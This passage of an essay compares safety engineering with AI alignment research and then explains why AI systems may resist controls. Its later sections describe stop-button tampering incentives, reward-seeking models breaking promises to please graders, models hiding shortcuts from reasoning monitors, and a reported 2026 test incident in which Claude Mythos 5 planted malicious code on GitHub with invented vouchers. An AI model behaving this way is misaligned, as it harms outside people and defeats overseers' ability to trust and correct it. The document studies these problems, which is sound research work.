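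The 2015 research priorities were a more serious effort. Russell and colleagues wrote them with advice from people at a conference that year, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting them. Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, gave feedback, and the document cites her work on "meaningful human control". The list of advisers includes no weapon-safety office or robot standards committee, though it ends with "and many others".

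The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president, Max Tegmark, was one of the document's three authors, then gave out grants. One supported Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so that money stayed within alignment research. Another went to André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, who works on proofs for computer-controlled physical systems. Platzer's grant is better evidence of contact than a citation, because it paid an outsider to work on AI safety.

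Standards bodies had at least one direct link as well. IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, which led to its fail-safe standard, had a committee on AGI and superintelligence. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute co-chaired it, and Mallah had also helped draft the 2015 priorities. The committee wrote recommendations, not a standard that a manufacturer could claim to meet. Its members had an obvious opportunity to talk to the engineers who drafted the fail-safe standard, but belonging to the same initiative doesn't show that they did.

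Regular joint workshops began only in 2018. That September, SAFECOMP, a long-running European conference on computer safety, hosted the first workshop on AI safety engineering. A similar series, SafeAI, began in January 2019 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. One of its organizers was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. In March 2022, SafeAI invited Johnson, a systems engineer from the US Naval Postgraduate School, who spoke about learning systems that recommend decisions in combat (*Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, 2022).

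Reference lists also began to combine alignment research with safety engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites *Concrete Problems* and a proposal to make AI systems debate each other, along with a handbook of system safety and a critique of Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The three alignment papers from before 2020 do not cite both fields.

### Similar ideas on both sides

People working on similar problems can arrive at similar ideas without contact. The engineers came first in some of these pairs and the alignment researchers in others.

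| Idea | Earlier text | Later text | Does the later text cite the earlier one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confining a program that nobody trusts | Anderson, 1972 | Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012 | No |
| Carrying out orders without harmful side effects | Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Yes |
| Safety guarantees that survive changes to the machine | Gordon, 1998 | Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012 | Yes |
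| Always staying within reach of a safe fallback | Sha, 2001 (Simplex) | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | No, but it cites other research on the idea |
| A machine that gets around its own shutdown | Omohundro, 2007 | Sterritt, 2011 | No |
| "Perverse instantiation" | Bostrom, 2014 | Department of Defense, 2021 | No, although it uses the phrase |
| Asking a person when the data look unfamiliar | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Department of Defense, 2021 | No |

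Some of the pairs marked "no" probably share a source, so these entries don't establish that anyone rediscovered anything. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers knew long before 2016 that a model can fail when new data differ from its training data. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a system could ask a person for help in such cases. In 2021 the Department of Defense recommended that engineers limit how uncertain a model's prediction may be, reject any prediction outside those limits and let a person decide. The department could have got this idea from almost any good textbook.

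The fallback idea has a similar history. In their influential alignment paper, Amodei and colleagues describe a machine that is allowed to pursue better performance as long as a cautious, well-understood policy could still bring it back to safety. This is very close to the switching rule in Simplex, but they took the idea from other work in control engineering, where researchers had studied for years which states a controlled system can reach.

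Omohundro and Sterritt both worried that a machine might not shut down when told to, but for different reasons. Omohundro argued that a machine would have a reason to resist because it can't complete its task once it is switched off. Sterritt argued that a robot that adapts could learn to ignore a self-destruct signal, and he didn't need to assume that it wants to survive. Russell and colleagues later cited Omohundro but not Sterritt.

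Slides that NDIA published in 2015 list gaps in the Pentagon's 2007 guide, including an autonomous system "usurping" its intended functions or human control. Alignment researchers published their paper introducing corrigibility the same year. The slides trace a related gap, on testing, to a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board. According to another set of NDIA slides, dated 2016, the old precepts assumed that software followed pre-programmed steps in a fixed order, and AI could make it unpredictable. These changes look like engineers extending their own checklist, and none of the vocabulary comes from alignment research. Independent discovery is therefore the simpler explanation, although nothing rules out borrowing.

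The phrase "perverse instantiation", however, suggests contact with alignment research. Many people could independently worry that a machine might take over from its operator, but they would be unlikely to come up with Bostrom's unusual phrase. Somebody who worked on the 2021 guide had almost certainly come across it, directly or at second hand. The guide doesn't define the term in its glossary or mention Bostrom in its reference list, so checking only the citations would have missed the clearest trace of alignment research in the Pentagon's text.

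## Explanations for the limited contact

Bostrom's phrase somehow got into the Pentagon's guide, so ideas could pass from one group to the other. People in both groups have suggested why so few did. Most of their explanations sound plausible, but some predict things that the record contradicts.

| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| Threat models: engineers worried about faulty machines, alignment researchers about capable ones with their own aims | Alignment authors reject engineering methods because a clever machine would get around them, and they borrow mainly from computer security |
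| Objects of study: certified physical systems or hypothetical general intelligence | Contact occurs where both sides study the same thing, and increases once general-purpose AI is in use |
| Venues: each side published where the other didn't look | Papers from academic conferences get across, while patents, standards and official guides don't |
| Funding, and unease about weapons | Alignment authors avoid research that the military paid for |
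| Mutual skepticism | Each side examines the other's methods and gives reasons for turning them down |
| Timing | Contact is rare while alignment research is tiny, and grows with it |

### A faulty machine or a capable one

Soares and Fallenstein argued in MIRI's 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, that a superintelligent system could develop its own tools for exerting control. Engineers who put a robot behind a fence know how far its arm can reach, but they would no longer know what the fence had to withstand if the robot could invent new ways of acting.

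This threat model has persisted. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, many of whom considered a takeover by misaligned AI the main danger. The interviewer acknowledged that the selection of experts was biased. The interviews also took place in 2023 and 2024, so they don't show why people didn't read safety engineers' work before 2020.

On the military side, Demmick and Fornoff listed 12 typical safety concerns for unmanned vehicles in their 2018 slides. Most are losses of control or communication, or mistakes such as firing at the wrong target. The only opponent on the list is a human enemy who captures, jams or takes over the vehicle.

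There are exceptions in both fields. NDU Press (2015), published by the US military's National Defense University, asks readers to consider "goal-driven, adaptive agents becoming an adversary instead of a tool". However, its examples are three computer worms, which human attackers created, and the Heartbleed security bug, which was a human mistake. Alignment research also has dissenters. Eric Drexler, who has long written about advanced AI, complains that the field assumes any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal, although no AI system has evolved through a struggle for survival. He thinks this assumption "approaches dogma".

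As the threat-model explanation predicts, Yampolskiy and Fox dismissed simple constraints because a clever machine would bypass them. The explanation's prediction about computer security, a field that deals with intelligent opponents, is only partly right. Russell and colleagues named computer security among the fields their research priorities needed, but Yampolskiy and Fox didn't cite Anderson, whose reference monitor assumed a hostile user. They did cite Weld and Etzioni, and also Gordon, despite rejecting fixed rules. So the difference in threat models helps explain why alignment authors built so little on the engineering work they had read, but not why they read some of it and missed the rest.

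### Machines with one job and machines with any job

The fullest statement from the alignment side is MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, which Nate Soares wrote at the end of 2015. He imagined people planning a Moon mission before anyone had invented calculus. Safety engineers would design escape systems and life support and check that the rocket's materials could survive the launch. Alignment researchers would work out the missing mathematics, starting with the simplified problem of how to fire a cannonball into orbit around a perfectly round Earth with no air. A rocket with safe parts could still miss the Moon if nobody knew how to plot its course.

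Soares called safety engineering "indispensable" but wanted new effort to go elsewhere. He thought smarter-than-human systems might be decades away and might not resemble existing software, which made it hard to tell which safety engineering would help. He also expected safety engineering to become part of ordinary AI development, while alignment research was still short of people.

This division of labor was reasonable, but it relied on a narrow view of safety engineering. Strong materials, escape systems and life support mostly protect people from the dangers of a design already chosen. System safety engineers start earlier, by asking whether the design needs to include the danger at all. They also study failures of specification, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Their textbooks probably cover more of Soares's problem than his comparison suggests.

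In its 2014 introduction, MIRI gave a more practical reason why existing methods would struggle. People will want to use a general AI in more and more settings, so it is hard to write a valid requirements specification or build a realistic test environment. The introduction cited a 2005 survey of methods for verifying AI software, so at least one person at MIRI knew some of the engineering literature.

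In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf made a similar diagnosis from the engineering side. Developers of automated cars define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car should work properly, such as highways in clear weather. General-purpose models have no such limits, so Khlaaf considers their overall risk intractable to evaluate. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and lists 17 sample application areas, from law to defense. If each area had ten uses, a developer would need 170 assessments, and a new version of the model might make them all out of date.

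Roel Dobbe goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe, who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, suggests that many safety-critical applications should use simpler models instead.

MIRI, Khlaaf and Dobbe therefore agree that the usual way of specifying and testing safety does not work for a machine with no fixed purpose. MIRI concluded that new theory was needed, while Khlaaf and Dobbe concluded that developers should build machines with narrower purposes. MIRI's conclusion is hard to avoid if companies are going to build general machines regardless, but a hospital deciding what to install this year can only act on Khlaaf and Dobbe's.

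The record fits this explanation fairly well. Alignment papers cited Gordon's work on learning agents and Fisher's on verified robots, which were closer to their subject than light curtains or fuzes. Contact also grew after general-purpose AI came into use, though the two fields still work differently. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports surprise that safety cases for the most advanced AI don't start by listing hazards, the normal first step for safety engineers.

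### What safety engineers object to

Khlaaf's main complaint is that AI researchers confuse a system that does what people intend with a safe system. In her example, an ordinary requirement for an automated car is to get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not change lanes if this would force other road users to brake, accelerate or turn at more than 2 meters per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time and still cause crashes.

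She is right about any system that simply does what its operator wants, because the operator may want something harmful. Her objection is weaker against researchers who want machines to respect everyone affected. And if the car's driving software is a neural network, getting it to obey the limit on lane changes is partly an alignment problem.

Khlaaf also argues that AI researchers have borrowed the wrong tools, or the right tools under the wrong names:

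- **Failure modes and effects analysis** goes through a machine's parts and asks how each could fail. It suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. A learned model's failures come from its design and training, and often from the way it interacts with everything around it.
- **Red teaming**, in computer security, means staging an attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful answers, which Khlaaf would call stress testing.
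- **Threat modeling** protects a system from its surroundings, whereas safety analysis protects the surroundings from the system.

The last distinction shows why the two sides misunderstand each other. A machine that disables its own stop function is both the source of the danger and the attacker. Khlaaf allows engineers to treat a threat as a type of hazard, which may cover this case, but they would have to list the machine itself as an attacker.

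She blames the misuse on "silos between communities" and on knowledge that safety and security practitioners never made explicit. She also concedes to the alignment side that nobody can yet calculate a tolerable failure rate for a large model. She grants that methods such as formal verification don't carry over to these models, because their designers determine how they learn but not what they learn.

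Dobbe's criticism comes from Leveson, who insists that reliability and safety are different. An accurate face-recognition system can reliably help a government persecute a minority. An unreliable weather forecast need not endanger a flight, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Safety therefore depends on how people, rules and machines work together, and testing a model alone cannot establish it. Dobbe also quotes Leveson's warning from 1995 that the worst software problems arise when nobody understands what the software should or shouldn't do. Alignment research barely existed then, so she was not criticizing it, and many alignment researchers would agree with her.

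Dobbe was responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published a week earlier. He acknowledges that the report discusses the need for system safety, though not in its summary or recommendations.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two veterans of dependable computing, argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that AI engineers are often unaware of the principles of dependable systems, while traditional engineers may not have considered how those principles apply to systems that are mostly AI. They call aligning opaque AI systems "an intractable problem" and consider the attention to existential risk a distraction. They want engineers to treat the AI as an untrusted black box and guard it with run-time monitors.

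Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is closer to alignment research than their language suggests. Like researchers who fear a deceptive machine, they want outside checks that don't depend on the machine's good intentions. But they expect that the checker will often have to be another AI system, and they don't discuss whether the two systems might cooperate against the people relying on them.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, argues that AI companies want to evaluate military AI by measuring its capabilities, and that these evaluations are displacing traditional safety assessments. A company could show that a targeting model can't help anyone build a biological weapon and still not know how often the model picks the wrong building.

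### One practitioner's account

In a 2026 essay, a systems safety engineer who also campaigns on existential risk from AI described designing safety cases and attending police-led investigations of failures. The engineer knew of no meaningful use of these methods in AI safety. In talks with some AI organizations, the engineer had met serious skepticism about whether system safety applied to their work.

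The engineer blamed both sides. Many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is, or refuse to see AI as a risk. Many AI safety researchers correctly doubt that old methods will transfer unchanged, but some then dismiss the whole discipline. The engineer had seen specification gaming while working on autonomous vehicles, where colleagues had to assume that the software would exploit any value they left undefined. If that experience is typical, the two fields have more in common than their different terminology suggests.

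This is one person's testimony, and it doesn't include the names or number of the organizations. The claim that the two communities are moving apart is also hard to reconcile with the joint workshops that began in 2018. Still, people rarely publish their reasons for turning down a consultant, so testimony may be the only way to learn about such conversations.

Like most of the evidence for mutual skepticism, the essay is also recent. Khlaaf, Dobbe, and Bloomfield and Rushby all wrote after 2020, when AI safety had become prominent enough to criticize, so their objections can't explain why engineers ignored alignment research in 2007. Skepticism better explains the limited contact on the alignment side. Yampolskiy and Fox gave their reasons for skepticism in 2012, though they didn't discuss any engineering standard.

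### Where each side published

Alignment papers cited outside work from academic conferences and journals, but no patents, standards or military guides. Only the explanation based on publication venue predicts this pattern. It also fits the engineers' behavior, since the Pentagon's guide cited no academic papers and much alignment research was on blogs.

Price probably explains only a small part of the limited contact. Standards bodies such as ISO charge for most of their documents, but anyone could read patents or the Pentagon's guides for free. The intended readership mattered more. Demmick and Fornoff described their guide as an aid for program managers, operational commanders and systems engineers, so a mathematician at MIRI had no reason to look for it.

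Alignment researchers had their own reasons for avoiding ordinary academic venues. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports three reasons that the AI professor David Krueger heard from researchers outside academia and posted in 2023: the people they wanted to reach were already working with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. To join the Alignment Forum, a leading site for alignment research, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. This would have discouraged an outside engineer with a good idea about stop functions.

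These statements concern machine-learning conferences in the 2020s, so they are only indirect evidence about weapon-safety engineers before 2020. Some of the remarks in Transformer concern earlier years. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", and the researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to that of someone approached by a religious recruiter. Both are recollections, but the early shortage of academic papers on alignment makes them believable.

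The two fields also work at different speeds. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Many formal methods of hazard analysis call for finding the risks before development starts, according to *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022). The paper describes an early-stage project at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center, to adapt these methods for faster teams. A developer who releases a model every few weeks could have found the standards impractical even after reading them all.

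### What studies of the field's culture found

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They looked at research papers, career advice, forums, forecasting and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company, and keep reading the community's papers there. Ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and from the study of existential risk influence all of these activities.

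A community that recruits this way has little need to look for people in aerospace or factory automation. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities out of their study, so they can't say whether engineers tried to join or whether the engineers' own profession was just as closed. Their paper also appeared in a special issue critical of the AI industry's power, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

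Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the field very differently in *AI Safety for Everyone*. On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. After screening, they kept 383, about one in seven.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with "undesirable behavior", which includes resistance to correction. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, and relatively few tested physical machines in the real world. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that the focus on existential risk may keep out people who approach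 safety from other directions.

Their sample supports the claim that much AI safety research deals with ordinary engineering problems. It is less useful for explaining the distance between alignment researchers and weapon-safety offices, because their method removed many papers from both groups. They left out forums and most preprints, where much alignment work appears, and excluded papers tied to one narrow application, which would rule out many studies of a particular aircraft or weapon. Searching for "robust" would also return many papers on noisy data. A paper can also resemble safety engineering even if its authors have read nothing from that field.

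The two studies are compatible if "AI safety" refers to both a large technical literature and a smaller, close-knit community. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds two conceptions of the field in use. One centers on catastrophe from very advanced AI, and the other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. The paper objects that each leaves out relevant work. The engineering conception, for example, would exclude people who reduce harm without using engineering methods.

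### Money and weapons

The military or NASA funded much of the engineering work, while alignment research has relied heavily on private donors. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, and that one funder, Coefficient Giving, has spent over $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on advanced AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

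Military funding does not seem to have kept alignment authors away, since they did not avoid research that the military paid for. The US Navy helped fund both Gordon's work and Weld and Etzioni's, and Russell and colleagues cited DARPA programs with approval. Funding probably mattered less directly, by determining which conferences people attended and whom they had to please. A grant could also bring in an outsider, as Platzer's did.

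There is even less evidence that unease about weapons kept alignment researchers from reading weapon-safety guides. Such unease would be natural among people who worry about AI catastrophes, but it is hard to find an alignment researcher who gives it as a reason, so for now this explanation is a guess.

### Timing, and which explanations can be combined

When NASA filed its patent application on self-destructing spacecraft in 2005, the inventors had very little alignment research to cite. Even ten years later, MIRI counted only "a handful of researchers" elsewhere who were starting to ask similar questions. Timing explains almost all of the engineers' silence before about 2012. It doesn't explain why alignment researchers seldom cited the engineers, because the patents, precepts and standards already existed when alignment researchers began to write. Nor does it explain why the Pentagon's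 2021 guide cites no alignment research.

Dated documents and reference lists support the explanations based on timing and venues. At first the engineers had no alignment research to read, and later each field published where the other seldom looked. Statements that alignment authors made at the time also give good support to the explanations based on different threat models and objects of study. These differences explain why little followed even when someone did find the other field's work. Yampolskiy and Fox, for example, read Gordon's work but were thinking about superintelligence and did not pursue it further.

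Mutual skepticism better explains the later period, since the evidence for it comes mostly from statements made in the 2020s and from recollection. It may be a result of the limited contact as much as a cause, because people who have never worked together easily misjudge each other's methods. It can also fade. Stephen Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, written from inside AI safety research, argues that safety is an ongoing struggle for institutions rather than a technical problem that can be solved once. The paper quotes Dobbe in support, and many system safety engineers would agree with its argument.

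Interviews with people who had ties to both groups before 2020 could test this sequence better than more citation counts. Such people include Bourgon and Mallah, who co-chaired the IEEE committee on superintelligence, and whoever added the term "perverse instantiation" to the Pentagon's guide.

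## Why a learning system may work against its controls: theory and experiments

Few of the engineering proposals addressed why a machine would work against its controls. Sterritt's remark about a robot learning to ignore a self-destruct signal and the Pentagon's precept against subverting human command came closest, but neither explained what the machine would gain by doing so. Alignment researchers have an explanation, and the basic version requires only arithmetic.

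### The incentive to avoid being stopped

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 points for delivering a load and nothing if someone stops it first. There is a 30% chance that someone will press the stop button. The robot could park a pallet in front of the button, but it would lose 1 point for the time this takes.

- If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points.
- If it blocks the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points.

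A robot that simply maximizes its points blocks the button. This is Omohundro's argument in numbers.

If the task is worth *V* points, the chance of being stopped is *p* and the robot loses *c* points by disabling the stop, then disabling it raises the robot's expected score whenever *c* is less than *p* × *V*. In the example, *p* × *V* is 3 points. Engineers who put the stop circuit on a separate controller raise *c*, ideally until the robot can't disable the circuit at all. But the limit on *c* also grows with the length of the job. If one pallet keeps the button blocked for 20 loads, blocking it is worth up to 60 points, so a robot that wouldn't gain by defeating a safeguard for one delivery may gain by defeating it for a month of deliveries.

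An obvious remedy is to punish tampering. With a penalty of 5 points and an even chance of getting caught, blocking yields 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 points on average, so the robot leaves the button alone. However, the penalty also gives the robot a reason to hide its tampering. If giving up another half point cuts the chance of getting caught to 10%, blocking yields 8 points on average and is again the better choice.

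The argument applies to a machine that can predict the effect of blocking the button and acts only to gain points. No real system fits that description exactly. The calculation gives the direction of the incentive, but only experiments can show how strongly a particular system responds to it.

### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues listed what they would want from a machine that accepts correction. It should tolerate or help attempts to change it or shut it down, and should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Any new systems it builds should also accept correction.

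One proposal they analyzed is to reward the machine for being stopped. The table shows the warehouse example with this reward added, on the assumption that the robot can press the button itself without a penalty.

| Points when stopped | Leaves the button alone | Blocks the button | Presses it itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | **9** | 0 |
| 5 | 8.5 | **9** | 5 |
| 8 | **9.4** | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | **10** |
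| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | **12** |

If the reward for a button press is too low, the robot blocks the button, and if it is too high, the robot presses the button itself and stops working. Any reward from about 6.7 to just under 10 gives the right behavior. A more capable robot leaves its designers less room for error. If it gets better at blocking, so that it loses only 0.1 points by doing so, the reward has to be at least 9.7.

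The solution known as "utility indifference" sets the reward for a button press equal to what the robot would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed the button. The robot then has no reason to block the button, but also no reason to keep it working. If the button breaks and repairing it reduces the robot's score by 0.1 points, the robot can expect 10 points without the repair and 9.9 with it.

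A stranger problem arises if the robot's reward for a button press depends on the average result in cases where nobody presses the button. Suppose loads are worth 10 points on good days and 4 on bad days, and the two are equally common. The robot would normally average 7. If it can get people to press the button only on bad days, every day without a press is a good one, so the reward for a press rises to 10 and the robot averages 10, gaining 3 points a day by manipulating the staff.

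None of the proposals in the 2015 paper met all the requirements, and Soares and colleagues acknowledged that the problem was "wide-open". The paper therefore gave engineers no design they could build.

### Safe interruptibility

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, studied a narrower problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). The paper deals with reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which brings more reward. When it rains, someone has to interrupt the robot and bring it in. The robot may learn from these interruptions that going outside brings little reward, and stay indoors even on dry days.

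Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Both of the standard rules they examined estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of what comes next:

- **Q-learning** uses the value of the *best* next action.
- **Sarsa** uses the value of the next action the robot *actually took*.

Suppose the robot is outside, its best next action is worth 10, and standing still is worth 0. Someone makes it stand still half the time. Q-learning still values being outside at 10, because the best action hasn't changed. Sarsa averages 10 and 0 to get 5, so a robot using Sarsa will prefer an indoor job worth 6. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in their sense, and that Sarsa becomes so too if it uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

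The proof requires that the interruption replace the robot's action without changing its reward. If someone carries the robot indoors and the robot records this as a fact about the world, even a robot using Q-learning will learn that going outside leads back inside. The robot also needs enough uninterrupted practice to learn the task, so people can't interrupt it every time from the start. The guarantee covers only what the robot learns in the long run.

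This is the alignment result closest to ordinary engineering, because a designer can use it to choose between two learning rules. It helps less with current language models, because companies usually train them with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what the model actually did. A language model may also have read about stop buttons, and could then reason about one that nobody has pressed.

### The off-switch game

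*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the robot knows what is valuable. The robot's goal is to achieve whatever the person wants, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 30% chance that it does 20 points of harm.

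- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, if the person approves the good plan and stops the bad one.

So the robot waits, and it has a reason to keep the off switch working, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

The robot's reason to wait weakens as the robot becomes more confident or the person less reliable. With the numbers above, waiting is better than acting as long as the person is right more than 54% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that its plan is good, the person has to be right more than 90% of the time. A Patriot operator with one minute to decide might not be that reliable. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, even if it is wrong.

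The first approach therefore depends on a correctly set reward, the second on a suitable learning rule, and the third on uncertainty that lasts. All three are proofs about simplified agents, which differ from real machines just as the models in the engineers' proofs do.

### Models that respond to their graders

Engineers could assume that the system they were testing did not respond to how they graded it. A brake, for example, stops a machine no faster when an assessor is measuring it. The assumption is less safe for a language model trained by reinforcement learning, where a grader, usually a program, scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do the task well or to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards good work, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which it has learned.

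Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. They tested each version as follows:

1. They made two copies of it.
2. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one way of writing a loop in computer code and users prefer another. The other copy got documents with the preferences reversed.
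3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks.
4. They compared how often each copy used a given style.

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favor is 50 percentage points. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training because a model may disbelieve a statement in its instructions or recognize it as a test.

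The later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone, because the gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

Coding style is harmless, but Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty in its place. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then reached a point where it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

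| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% was its usual behavior. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed that behavior. The 9% could be good news, since it shows the model can keep a promise, but a model that is honest because honesty scores well may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is scoring.

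*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a simpler case. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to a different model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on its tests. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. However, the trend in o3 varied between tasks, and the versions tested were not the finished product. Some models, including OpenAI's later GPT-5.5, also treated the conflict between grader and user as a test. GPT-5.5 then chose the user's style, so the method may underestimate the problem in the models most aware of being tested.

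### Faults that disappear from view

Replacing a welded relay removes the fault, but training a language model against a fault may only teach it not to show it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that did this by accident. Engineers had meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to the reasoning it wrote before answering. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

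The penalty seems to have affected the visible sign of the fault as well as the fault itself. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. This was a single accidental run, not a controlled trial, but the mechanism is the same as in the fining example, where the robot pays to hide the pallet.

Højmark and colleagues expect a similar difficulty in removing reward-seeking itself. If a model misbehaves because it predicts that the grader won't penalize the misbehavior, training can correct that prediction while the model keeps choosing its actions by predicting what the grader will reward.

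Some training does improve behavior beyond the faults it targets. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior to about zero in a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, which is the repair an engineer would naturally try first, its test score improved but its results in separate audits did not.

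### The July 2026 incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave several models exercises that required them to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute later found 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

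Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of Mythos 5's 43. The testers had switched on internet access deliberately and turned off Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then found that a machine in the exercise contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to plant malware in a project there run by developers unconnected to the test. It submitted the malicious code and invented people to vouch for it. An outside developer ran some of the code in isolation and warned the maintainers, who did not accept the change. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the model was still pressing them when it reached its text limit. According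 to AISI (2026), the incident caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model had simply mistaken real people for characters. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person, and let the model continue with simulated tools. They also asked it separately about the situation.

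With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, yet even with 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The explicit prohibition clearly helped, but a stop function that failed one time in eight would not reach even the lowest safety integrity level.

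Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument that the model made, and every one favored the conclusion that the target was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers think the model was probably reasoning toward whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they lack the training data to confirm this. Such reasoning could mislead anyone who supervises a model by reading its written thoughts.

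Anthropic replayed the same run from different points. According to Bot Mutiny, 83% of the replays that started early on led to an attack. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people, the share fell to 13%. After the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record made clear that the developers were real.

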